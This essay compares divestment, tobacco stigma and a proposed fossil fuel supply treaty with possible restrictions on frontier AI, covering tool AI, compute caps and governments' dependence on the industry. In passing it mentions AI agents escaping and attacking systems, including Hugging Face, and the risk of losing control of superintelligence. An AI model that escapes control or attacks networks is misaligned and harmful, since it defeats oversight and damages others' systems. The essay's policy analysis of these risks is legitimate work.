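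Divestment campaigners started with the moral argument and struggled to persuade ordinary investors. Divestment gained support after 2015, when Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, warned that fossil fuel reserves might lose their value. When New York City's pension funds considered divesting, campaigners suggested starting with coal because the funds had less invested in it and its prospects were poor.

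Blondeel and colleagues say little about alternative fuels, and they present their two cases as a first check of the theory rather than proof. But DuPont's case fits the theory well. DuPont and environmentalists formed what Maxwell and Briscoe call a coalition of "the green and the greedy". The company wanted profitable new chemicals, environmentalists wanted to save the ozone layer, and both supported the same treaty.

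### Cigarettes came into disgrace first

Cigarettes are a counterexample to the strong claim that stigma always has to wait for a cheap substitute. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 42% in 1965 to about 32% in 1983, and Minnesota restricted smoking in most public places in 1975. Nicotine gum reached American pharmacies only in 1984, and smokers needed a prescription until 1996. A day's supply could cost as much as a pack of cigarettes. E-cigarettes arrived in the mid-2000s.

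Swedes had used snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, for about two centuries. The European Union banned its sale in 1992 and exempted Sweden when the country joined. Other European governments therefore campaigned against cigarettes while keeping a less harmful substitute off the market.

Quitting smoking saves money, so a defender of the strong version could answer that smokers don't need a substitute. But quitting is still very hard for someone who is addicted. A better answer is that most people who condemned smoking did not smoke, so they had nothing to give up. This suggests the more accurate claim that stigma spreads easily when the people who impose it are not the ones who have to give something up.

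Substitutes may still have sped up the decline. Sweden has one of Europe's lowest smoking rates, and many Swedish men use snus instead. *E‐cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation* cites English research in which more smokers succeeded in quitting as e-cigarettes became more popular, although it's unclear whether vaping was the reason. Some researchers worry that vaping makes smoking look normal again, because exhaled vapour resembles smoke. Others reply that seeing people vape makes only vaping look normal.

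A separate dispute is whether selling substitutes restores a company's standing. In a leaked plan covering 2014 to 2024, Philip Morris International complained of its "demonization" and made "normalization" a priority, according to *Identifying misleading corporate narratives*. The paper also found that, between 2012 and 2019, the company talked mostly about transformation to the public but told investors about the strength of its cigarette brands. Smoke-free products brought in about 19% of its revenue in 2019, according to the company's accounts.

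That share had risen to nearly 40% by 2024, which makes the company's claim to be changing more credible than it was. But so far, its new products have improved its finances more than its reputation. It still sells hundreds of billions of cigarettes a year, and the World Health Organization still tells governments to keep it out of health policy.

### Tool AI as the substitute

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed a substitute for superintelligence. He heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023), an essay he later expanded, he argues that governments should block both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system.

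Developers could still build "tool" AI, which has only one or two of the three traits of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A driverless car is autonomous and intelligent but can only drive. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold does one scientific task extremely well, predicting the shapes of proteins. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, says people would not have to give up the huge promise of AI.

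Others defend similar ideas. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* argues for powerful narrow AI on the grounds that nobody will ever be able to prove that a self-improving AGI shares human values. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

Relying on tool AI means giving up more than freezing AI at today's models. When Aguirre was writing, the best-known general models did little without a person directing them. Companies now pay for agents that work for hours on their own, and a strict rule favouring tools would take some of these away. A freeze would let customers keep them, but it would also preserve the kind of agent that attacked Hugging Face.

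### How much demand cheaper models could meet

Cheaper models can already do much of what people use AI for. Stanford University's AI Index calculated that in November 2022 it cost $20 to process a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, with a model that scored about 65% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. By October 2024, a model with the same score cost 7 cents. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed ones, a gap that someone who wants help with a letter would hardly notice.

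The main objection is that the customers who pay most want the best general system available. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed companies that build on AI models and found that these companies usually moved to the newest model instead of saving money with an older one. The share of their work that ran on open-weight models had fallen from 19% to 13% in six months. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools would also lose to agents, because having a person approve every step slows the work down.

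This shows that few companies would give up the best model unless their competitors did too. A law firm with last year's model might lose clients to a rival with this year's, but neither would be at a disadvantage if nobody could train a better model. DuPont had a similar concern. Maxwell and Briscoe report that it supported the Montreal treaty only after American officials assured it that European producers would not gain an advantage.

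No AI developer has DuPont's financial reason to change sides, though. DuPont could replace a poor business with a better one, whereas frontier developers would give up the product their investors are paying for. A freeze would save them the cost of training ever larger models, which might appeal to a company losing as much money as OpenAI. But rivals would soon match the frozen models, which would push prices down.

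In one respect, giving up superintelligence should be easier than giving up coal or cigarettes, because nobody has it yet. Keep The Future Human compares superintelligence to eugenics and the bioengineering of humans, which governments have limited without waiting for a substitute. But few people were hoping for those, while many hope superintelligence will cure diseases. A patient dying of one may not accept a cheaper chatbot as a substitute, and would be easier to persuade if a narrow system like AlphaFold had already led to a cure.

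## Governments that depend on the industry

Like customers of frontier AI, a government that depends on an industry for tax revenue, growth or defence would need a substitute before it could shun that industry. Tobacco and oil mainly give governments money. AI brings in little tax so far, but it supports American growth, and officials in Washington and Beijing think their country's power depends on it.

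### How a state becomes a partner

In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, which it warned might cause it to miss a $2.5 billion payment to the states under the 1998 settlement. California alone stood to lose $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*. So 37 attorneys general asked the judge for a smaller bond, although most of their states had sued the company a few years earlier.

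Christine Gregoire, who led the effort in Washington State, said she was not trying to "bail out big tobacco" but to protect taxpayers, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. She had a point, since a bankrupt company could not have paid the states or the Illinois smokers. The judge cut the bond to $6.8 billion. *Smoke, and State Mirrors*, an editorial in The Christian Science Monitor, complained that states now had to look after the financial health of companies they had accused of selling an unhealthy product.

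Borrowing had made the states more dependent on the companies. Many had raised money immediately by selling bonds that they would repay from future settlement payments. By April 2003, governments in 17 states had issued about $19 billion of these bonds, according to *Philip Morris makes tobacco payment, market still leery*. Most of the large issuers listed in the New York City Comptroller's *Up in Smoke* used at least some of the money to cover budget gaps. After the Illinois verdict, Virginia had to cancel a $767 million bond sale, Governing reported.

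The bonds should also have made governments less dependent on cigarette sales, because investors now carried the risk that Americans would smoke less. Sales then fell much faster than investors had expected. In June 2026, a body that Nassau County, New York, had set up to sell its bonds missed a $36 million payment, the first default in an $80 billion market, according to Bloomberg's *Default shakes a US$80bil corner of Muni Market* (2026). New York City has avoided default only by supporting its bonds with money it would otherwise have kept.

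The states' dependence therefore didn't keep Americans smoking, but it may have made the states less eager to help them stop. In the 2026 fiscal year the states will collect $21.7 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes and spend 3.4% of it on preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* (2026).

### Governments that own the cigarette maker

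In China, the authority that regulates tobacco also runs the country's biggest cigarette manufacturer. The business produced $244 billion in profits and taxes in 2025, about 7% of government revenue and nearly as much as China says it spends on defence, NDTV reported. *SOEs to share more after-tax profits with govt* (Wang, 2026) reports that tobacco transfers 35% of its profits to the government, the highest rate of any state industry. The government needs this money more now that its income from land sales has shrunk, according to Stanford APARC's *Matthew Kohrman Quoted in the New York Times on Rising Cigarette Consumption*.

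Chinese cigarette packs still carry only text warnings, and Assunta reports that local governments have become less committed to tobacco restrictions because they want the tax revenue. But revenue can't fully explain China's policy. Tax makes up 52% of the price of the best-selling brands, compared with more than 80% in Britain and New Zealand, according to Sixth Tone. A finance ministry that cared only about money would probably raise the tax. Managers at China's cigarette maker also help write the rules, an advantage that Philip Morris lacks.

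Japan's finance minister holds 37.55% of Japan Tobacco, according to the company's *Integrated Report 2026*. At the 2025 dividend of 234 yen a share, the stake brought in about 156 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. The law requires the state to keep at least a third of the company and lets the minister approve its directors. The finance ministry also decides on tobacco taxes and, Assunta reports, is responsible for protecting the company's profitability. Japan has no legal ban on tobacco advertising. A 2011 law required the government to explore selling its stake, but it still owned the shares at the end of 2025.

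Governments have begun to invest in the AI industry too. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI and Qatar in Anthropic, both through state-owned funds. These stakes are much smaller than the Japanese government's stake in the country's cigarette maker. But if a government owned a third of a frontier AI developer, the officials who decided whether the developer's next model was safe would work for one of its largest shareholders.

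### A tax that grows while sales fall

Governments can profit from cigarettes and still reduce smoking, because many smokers keep buying when the price goes up. In rich countries, a 10% rise in price cuts sales by about 4%, according to *Tobacco Tax Increases*. Suppose a shop sells 100 packs at $10 each, of which $6 is tax, so the government collects $600. If the government adds another dollar of tax, the shop sells 96 packs and the government collects $672, which is 12% more.

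WHO's *Tobacco taxation* estimates that cigarette excise raised $361 billion worldwide in 2018, and that an extra dollar a pack everywhere would have raised 49% to 61% more. *Taxing tobacco for better health and higher public revenues* simulated raising Serbia's excise by 15% a year for two years and found that this would cut sales by about 5% a year and increase excise revenue by about 7%. Geo News' *Pakistan sees record tobacco tax revenue, major drop in cigarette production* reported that Pakistan collected a record amount of tobacco tax in 2024 while cigarette production fell by more than 28%. However, official production figures can miss untaxed cigarettes.

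Australia shows that tobacco tax revenue can grow while smoking falls, but only up to a point. Between 2000–01 and 2022–23, the country's tobacco tax revenue rose by 38% after inflation, according to Tobacco in Australia's *Revenue from tobacco taxes in Australia*, while smoking fell sharply. But smokers then turned to cheap illegal cigarettes. The federal government expected only A$4.1 billion from the excise in 2025–26, down from a peak of about A$16 billion in 2019–20, according to AAP's *Up in smoke*. A change in collection dates had inflated the peak figure.

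The fall in legal sales is only partly good news for health. A record low of 5.6% of Australians said they smoked daily in 2025, but about 80% of nicotine products were illicit that year. The University of Sydney's *Three things Australia must do to end the tobacco wars* (2026) suggests that people may under-report illegal smoking, and calls for a lower tobacco tax. The treasurer has refused to cut the tax, even though a cut might bring some smokers back to legal, taxed cigarettes. Tobacco provided only about 2% of federal revenue in 2022–23, so Australia could afford to lose most of that revenue.

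Saudi Arabia couldn't do the same with oil, because oil supplied about 60% of its government's revenue in 2024. To replace that money, the government would have to collect two and a half times as much from everything else as it does now, and much of the non-oil economy depends on the state spending its oil revenue.

### How much American growth comes from AI

The United States government depends on AI more for economic growth than for tax revenue. Companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on American data centres and their equipment. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) projects spending of $10.3 trillion on the whole AI buildout between 2025 and 2032, which would be larger relative to the economy than the railway boom.

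Estimates of what this adds to growth vary widely, partly because economists are measuring different things.

| Estimate | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, September 2025 | 0.1% annual growth in the first half of 2025 without data centres and information technology | Growth after subtracting that spending |
| Torsten Slok of Apollo, November 2026 | 1.3 percentage points | Contribution of AI-related investment to recent growth |
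| Furman, November 2026 | 0.3% | How much larger data centre spending has made the economy |
| Furman, November 2026 | 0.6% | The same, including the boom in AI shares |

The 2025 figure comes from Lichtenberg (2025), *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, and Slok's comes from EconoTimes (2026), *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*. Furman (2026), *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Data centre spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. Imports don't add to US GDP, so a chip made in Taiwan counts towards Taiwan's. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI's contribution to growth in 2025 looks smaller after subtracting imports.

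In Furman's model, if the data centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would hurt but fall well short of a recession, though he warns that this is only one model. Capital Economics, a research firm, also expects no recession if demand for AI services holds up, and thinks Taiwan and South Korea are more exposed, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). A ban on training superintelligence should do less economic damage than either scenario, since companies would still need data centres to run existing models.

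The stock market is a bigger political obstacle. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. If a president restricted frontier AI, share prices might fall the same day, shrinking the retirement savings of millions of voters.

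Much of the growth people expect from AI has not arrived yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, found only small effects on jobs and productivity so far. Governments are paying to attract the industry before they know what they will get. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up about $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year by exempting them from sales tax.

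### What governments want from AI besides money

The American and Chinese governments have both said they want to lead the world in AI, which neither has ever said about cigarettes. In his introduction to the White House's July 2025 AI plan, "Winning the Race", President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

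American defence and intelligence agencies already use frontier models. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic built versions of Claude for agencies that handle classified material.

This dependence protects the industry better than it protects any one company. After Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use in February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term normally reserved for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. It could treat an American developer this way because OpenAI was ready to take over. The episode offers campaigners little comfort, though, because the government was punishing Anthropic for wanting limits.

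### Whether a lost lead is harder to replace than lost revenue

A government can replace tobacco revenue with another tax, but it may be unable to regain a military lead once it gives one up. Arms makers quickly returned to favour when the United States began to rearm, which suggests that a military lead matters more than money.

Governments don't always put their lead in AI first, however. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so he may have thought he was protecting the American lead as well as raising money. But many American security experts thought he was giving up the lead for money.

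A military lead also differs from tax revenue in that its value depends on what a rival does. If Australians quit smoking, Australia loses its tobacco tax whether or not Indonesians quit too, and an agreement that every country must stop selling oil would make the loss of revenue no easier for Saudi Arabia to bear. But if China and the United States both stopped training more capable models, neither would fall behind the other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles, which neither would have done alone. Strategic value is therefore probably a harder barrier than revenue for a government acting by itself, but an agreement that both sides could verify would remove much of that barrier.

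### A weapon nobody can control

Some opponents of superintelligence deny that governments would lose any strategic advantage by forgoing it. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, calls the contest to build it a suicide race, because he believes whoever finished first would lose control of it. If he is right, winning would gain a government nothing, and it should want to stop even if China carried on.

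Biological weapons are the best precedent. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them without waiting for the Soviet Union, partly because his advisers thought they were too unpredictable to be of much military use. Most countries later joined a treaty banning them. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme, so its leaders evidently thought the weapons had some military use.

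This argument is harder to apply to AI, because models become more useful to an army as they become more capable, and nobody knows at what point people would lose control of them. A general might accept that superintelligence would be uncontrollable and still want the model just below it. The escape of OpenAI's agents is a warning to military customers, since an agent that attacks the wrong network could start a war. But it also showed that the agents could break into other people's systems, an ability intelligence agencies want.

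Rival governments can agree on at least some limits on AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by saying so, because neither wanted to hand those decisions to a machine.

American states have gone further in restraining AI companies. In 2026 California began enforcing a law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York paused construction of the largest data centres, and California and other states sued OpenAI. California took these steps even though it relies heavily on income tax from well-paid technology workers, including tax on their gains from shares.

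Unlike the states, the federal government has to defend the country against China. Trump gave the AI race as a reason for his December 2025 order against state AI laws, arguing that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation.

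## A treaty on supply: the fossil fuel proposal as a model for AI

President Trump's argument for leaving AI companies free would be much weaker if China had to stop too, which would take a treaty. Climate campaigners want a treaty for fossil fuels that would be a supply-side policy, meaning it would limit the production of coal, oil and gas rather than how much people burn.

### Why climate treaties left production alone

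The UN climate convention of 1992 and the agreements that followed it deal with greenhouse gas emissions. The Paris Agreement doesn't mention fossil fuels, as Newell, Van Asselt and Daley point out in *What could a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty look like?* A country's target covers what it burns at home, so Norway can export oil for decades and still meet its target.

Oil producers helped to keep it this way. According to *A Fossil Fuel Phaseout?* (2026), negotiators failed to agree on a voting rule in 1992, and the talks have needed consensus ever since, which in practice gives every government a veto. *Climate's coalition of the willing* (Farand, 2026) reports that the Gulf states and Russia repeatedly blocked attempts to discuss fossil fuels themselves. Only two summits have agreed to anything about moving away from fossil fuels. Glasgow did so in 2021, on coal power and subsidies,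 and Dubai did in 2023.

There was also a respectable reason to focus on emissions. A government with an emissions target can look for its cheapest cuts, such as closing a coal plant, insulating homes or protecting a forest. The target can also cover methane from cattle, which a limit on oil drilling would not reduce.

### The case for cutting supply as well

If Europeans switch to electric cars, they buy less oil, the price falls, and people elsewhere burn more. If a producer leaves oil underground, the price rises and rivals pump more, which is the leakage problem again. In 2018 Fergus Green and Richard Denniss argued for "cutting with both arms of the scissors", because the two effects on price push in opposite directions and partly cancel. The treaty's campaign director used the same image in Sierra's *What Is the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty?*

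According to Newell and colleagues, governments plan to produce 110% more fossil fuel by 2030 than is consistent with keeping warming below 1.5°C.

Green, a political theorist, also made a moral case in a separate 2018 paper on what he called anti-fossil fuel norms. A ban on new coal mines is easy to understand, and people can see when a government breaks it, whereas few know whether their country is on course for a 40% cut in emissions. He thought such bans could spread between countries in a way that emissions targets had not. They are politically vulnerable, however, because limiting supply raises fuel prices, which voters also notice.

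### What the treaty would require

In 2020 Peter Newell and Andrew Simms set out the idea in an academic article, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, countries with them promised to work towards disarmament, and all could still use nuclear power peacefully.

The fossil fuel version also has three parts. Governments would stop approving new coal mines and oil and gas fields. They would then phase out existing production, with rich countries going first. They would also help workers and poorer countries find other sources of income. Newell and colleagues cite research on a fair timetable.

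| | Richest producers | Poorest producers |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in oil and gas output by 2030 | 74% | 14% |
| End of oil and gas production | 2034 | 2050 |
| End of coal production | 2030 | 2040 |

*The coal dates are for developed and developing countries as a whole.*

No rich producer will cut its oil and gas production by three quarters in the next four years, so negotiators would have to start from later deadlines. The money could come from a tax on fossil fuel profits or from the subsidies governments now give the industry. Members would report their production and planned projects, and those that broke the rules could lose the treaty's benefits or face trade measures.

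Some interested governments worry about verifying compliance. Saint Lucia's director of finance asked how anyone would track a phase-out and warned that some nations might commit to one "without any concrete evidence", according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Coalition of countries call for Santa Marta Conference to recognise need* (2026).

### Thirty backers and very little oil

Vanuatu became the first country to call for the treaty, at the United Nations in September 2022. Global Voices' *At UN SIDS4, Caribbean and Pacific nations reinforce call* (2024) listed thirteen backers by May 2024: Colombia, Timor-Leste, Antigua and Barbuda, and ten Pacific island states (Fiji, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Niue, Palau, Samoa, the Solomon Islands, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu). Micronesia joined later that year. The Guardian's *Pakistan and Bahamas join push for global pact* reported two more.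 Saint Kitts and Nevis followed in June 2025, and Cambodia became the eighteenth that November, as Down To Earth's *COP30* reported.

A year later the campaign claimed 30 participating countries. The newest included Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guatemala, Panama, Nepal, Kenya and Ghana, according to Anadolu Agency's *Fosil yakıt kullanımını sonlandırmak için uluslararası girişime katılan ülke sayısı 30'a çıktı*.

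That count is generous. *Kenya Moves Towards Fossil Fuel Treaty Partnership to Support Clean Energy Transition* (Kamuskay, 2026) explains that Kenya's energy ministry signed a document about exploring a partnership, which does not mean that Kenya has formally joined. In April a Ghanaian official said that Ghana would need approval from its cabinet and then parliament to join. Governments have not yet begun to negotiate a text, so even full members have only agreed to take part in discussions.

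The countries backing the treaty also produce very little fossil fuel. Those named here account for roughly 1% of the world's oil, and about the same share of gas and coal. Colombia, the largest fossil fuel producer among them in April 2026, pumps less than 1% of the world's oil. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative also lists 199 cities and regional governments as supporters. One is California, which pumps more oil than any of the countries named here except Colombia, but an American state cannot sign a treaty.

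### The bigger meeting in Santa Marta

In December 2024 ministers from the treaty countries agreed to start a series of conferences outside the UN climate talks, and Colombia offered to host the first. The need for these conferences seemed greater after the 2025 UN summit in Brazil, where more than 80 countries asked for a plan to move away from fossil fuels, but oil producers blocked it. In April 2026 Colombia and the Netherlands hosted 57 countries for the first conference, held in Santa Marta, a coal port on the Caribbean.

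People often confuse going to Santa Marta with supporting the treaty, but they are very different commitments.

| | Treaty group | Santa Marta conference |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 18 in April 2026; 30 in November, by the campaign's count | 57 |
| Larger members | Colombia, Pakistan | Brazil, Canada, Nigeria, the UK |
| Economic weight | About 1% of world oil production | About 20% of world energy supply and 30% of demand |
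| What they agreed to do | Discuss a binding treaty | Discuss how to move away from fossil fuels |

The figures for the participants' shares of supply and demand come from Mongabay's *Santa Marta report by 57 nations defines rapid fossil fuel transition path* (2026). IISD's *What Happened in Santa Marta?* says the participants may not yet agree on timelines or on who should do what. Canada, for example, did not endorse a treaty by attending, though the treaty campaign somewhat blurs the difference between attending and endorsing. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Santa Marta Report Analysis* calls the hosts' report the strongest global support so far for a treaty, but acknowledges that most of the report records what participants said, not what they agreed.

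### Colombia leaves and COP31 fails

Colombia's previous president, Gustavo Petro, stopped awarding contracts for oil and gas exploration. His successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026 promising to revive exploration. By November Colombia had withdrawn from the Santa Marta coalition, according to AsiaOne's *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026). The new environment minister, Fabio Arjona, argued that Petro's restrictions had contributed to gas shortages and pushed some industries towards dirtier fuels.

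It is unclear whether Colombia has also left the treaty group. If it has, the remaining countries named above together pump only about 0.25% of the world's oil. Colombia mattered to the campaign because it had given up something valuable, but one election reversed that. Campaigners can reply that this is why they want a binding treaty, but governments can leave treaties too, as the United States has done twice with the Paris Agreement.

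The UN's own talks did no better. At COP31, the November 2026 summit in Turkey, the Turkish and Australian hosts proposed an overall deal that did not clearly mention curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). They blocked it using the consensus rule, which oil producers had long used to keep fossil fuels out of agreements.

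The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance* accused European governments of demanding the words "fossil fuels" while blocking money for poorer countries, and of including almost no new policies in their national plans. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries accepted a target of getting 35% of the energy people use from electricity by 2035. That target is about demand, so a country can meet it without closing any oil wells.

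Tuvalu and Ireland will host a second conference in July 2027. At that conference, the campaign hopes to advance a formal mandate to negotiate the treaty, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31*.

### Whether small countries can start a norm

Critics say a treaty without the big producers would change nothing. China, Russia and the United States were not invited to Santa Marta. If countries with 1% of the world's oil stopped pumping it, other producers would replace part of the lost supply, and the effect on the climate would be too small to notice. Rajat Jariwal, an Indian lawyer who thinks the proposal has merit, told Farand that for now its weight is "more moral than operative".

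Supporters of the fossil fuel treaty cite the landmine ban as a precedent. In the 1990s the United States and Russia opposed a ban in the UN forum that dealt with such weapons, so other governments negotiated one elsewhere and signed it in 1997. Alex Rafalowicz, who directs the fossil fuel treaty campaign, argues that such agreements also affect countries that stay out, because those countries come under pressure to conform and the market shrinks. The United States never joined the landmine ban, but in 2014 it gave up using antipersonnel mines outside the Korean peninsula.

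The landmine ban also shows how such a norm can weaken. The United States loosened its landmine policy in 2020 and sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland, all worried about Russia, then left the treaty. Landmines were also easy to give up in peacetime, since no economy depends on them.

Importers may be better countries to rely on than small producers. According to Climate Analytics (2026), the countries at Santa Marta account for 48% of the world's gas imports and 34% of its oil imports. If they agreed to buy less, even exporters that had signed nothing would lose sales. Such an agreement could provoke retaliation, though. An American lawyer told Farand that "cartel-like behaviour" angers President Trump.

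### What supply means for AI

A treaty on AI could limit supply at three points.

| What to limit | Who controls it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the best, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine TSMC needs | Chips already sold keep working for years |
| Large training runs | About ten developers, nearly all in the United States and China | They happen inside private buildings |
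| Data centres | Many companies in many countries | The same building can train models or serve customers |

A supply treaty would be easier to reach for AI than for oil in one important way, because so few companies and countries would have to agree. Dozens of countries produce oil, and anyone with a suitable field and some money can start producing it. Nobody has yet built a commercial equivalent of ASML's best chipmaking machines, although China is trying hard.

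In an AI treaty, the first part of the fossil fuel proposal, an end to new production, would become a freeze, but American and Chinese negotiators would disagree about what to freeze. If they capped the size of training runs, Chinese developers could keep increasing theirs until they reached the cap, and the American lead would shrink. If they stopped the production of new chips, the United States would keep its advantage. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had tracked, and China had 15%.

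A freeze on AI would be harder to enforce than one on fossil fuels, because a government can close a coal mine but cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Limits on chips would still help with the largest models, which need a lot of hardware to run, but would do little about smaller ones.

### A cap that has to keep falling

A tonne of coal releases about as much carbon dioxide now as it did in 1990, but a given amount of computation produces a better AI model every year because researchers find more efficient methods. In 2024, researchers led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months.

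If that continued, a cap that started at *C*₀ would have to shrink to keep models from improving:

cap after *t* months = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/8)

| Years after the freeze | What a fixed cap would allow, compared with the start | Cap needed to hold models steady, if it starts at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 100 |
| 2 | 8 times | 12.5 |
| 4 | 64 times | 1.6 |
| 6 | 512 times | 0.2 |

After four years, a developer that obeyed a fixed cap could train a model that would have needed 64 times as much computation when the freeze began.

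The table probably exaggerates the problem, because researchers discover many efficient methods by running large experiments, which a freeze would restrict. The estimate is also uncertain (the halving time could be between five and fourteen months) and comes from models released up to 2023. But developers now get much of their improvement from letting a model reason for longer after training, which a cap on training would not limit.

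A gradually falling cap on the size of new models is the closest AI equivalent to a phase-out. Coal does harm as long as people burn it, so a climate treaty has to end its use. An AI treaty could let companies keep running existing models while the cap stops them from training new ones as large.

### Who would be owed something

The proposed fossil fuel treaty would give poor producing countries more time and money because they depend on the industry. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Santa Marta Process Begins* (2026) reports that a Ghanaian official said at Santa Marta that fossil fuels pay for essential public services in Ghana. The United States and China, the main producers of frontier AI, have a much weaker claim to compensation. Taiwan and South Korea have a better one, since their economies rely heavily on selling chips.

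Investors would also seek compensation. Panama's climate representative complained in April that investors' lawsuits stop his country from blocking new fossil fuel projects. In 2022 an arbitration tribunal ordered Italy to pay the oil company Rockhopper about €190 million for refusing it permission to drill near the coast, although another panel annulled the award in 2025. Foreign owners of half-built data centres might bring similar claims.

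Countries without frontier AI would have a different claim, because they would be giving up possible benefits, such as new medicines, to reduce a risk that other countries created. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tried to address a similar complaint by promising access to peaceful nuclear technology. India still refused to sign, because the treaty let five countries keep their bombs. An AI treaty could promise poorer countries cheap use of existing models. Letting them use the models over the internet would be safer than handing over copies, which nobody could take back. But they would then depend on American or Chinese companies that could cut them off.

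### AI treaties already on paper

No prominent proposal for an AI treaty appears to copy the fossil fuel one. Most draw directly on the nuclear treaties that Newell and Simms borrowed from, but these proposals would limit supply in much the same way. Anthony Aguirre, for example, who wants tool AI instead of superintelligence, would cap training runs at 10²⁷ operations.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft agreement with a far stricter limit of 10²⁴ training operations. Governments would also track AI chips, move all but small clusters into monitored buildings, and ban research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. The research ban is meant to prevent efficiency gains that would make a fixed cap less effective over time. It is also the hardest rule to enforce,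 because people can share a new training method by email. The researchers accept that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

The two proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand, so even supporters of a cap disagree widely about where to set it. At the rate Ho's team estimated, efficiency gains would make up that difference in less than seven years.

The institute's draft also reverses Vanuatu's approach of starting with small countries. It depends on a coalition led by the United States and China, because a promise by Tuvalu not to train superintelligence would require no sacrifice and restrain nobody. But some smaller countries have more power over AI than any treaty backer has over oil. The Netherlands, which co-hosted Santa Marta, could slow the production of advanced chips everywhere by stopping ASML's exports. It already restricts sales to China, largely because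 Washington asked it to. Cutting off TSMC, which makes the chips that American developers need, would mean defying Washington.

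## Whether a broadly useful technology can be stigmatized

A government would find it easier to restrict AI chips or sign a treaty if its voters thought AI companies were disreputable. Sceptics answer that AI is too useful for that to happen. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lasting stigma attaches to products that harm people when used as intended.
2. AI mostly benefits the people who use it.
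3. People who benefit from a product defend the company that makes it.
4. So AI will resist stigma.

The first premise has to mean that *only* such products attract lasting stigma, because otherwise AI could be an exception. It also has to be about harm to the product's own users, because a product can be good for its users and bad for everyone near them, and in that case the second premise would not rule out stigma.

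### Useful products that people condemned

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stops engines from knocking, which let carmakers build more powerful and efficient engines. Three years later, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, some after hallucinating. New York City banned leaded petrol, but in 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for prohibiting it, and leaded petrol went on to fuel most of the world's cars.

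In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. The US government had already begun to reduce lead in petrol, and the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Putting lead in car fuel is now close to taboo, though many small planes still burn leaded fuel. But the stigma applied only to the additive. People kept driving, refiners found other ways to prevent engine knocking, and hardly anyone blames General Motors for leaded petrol today.

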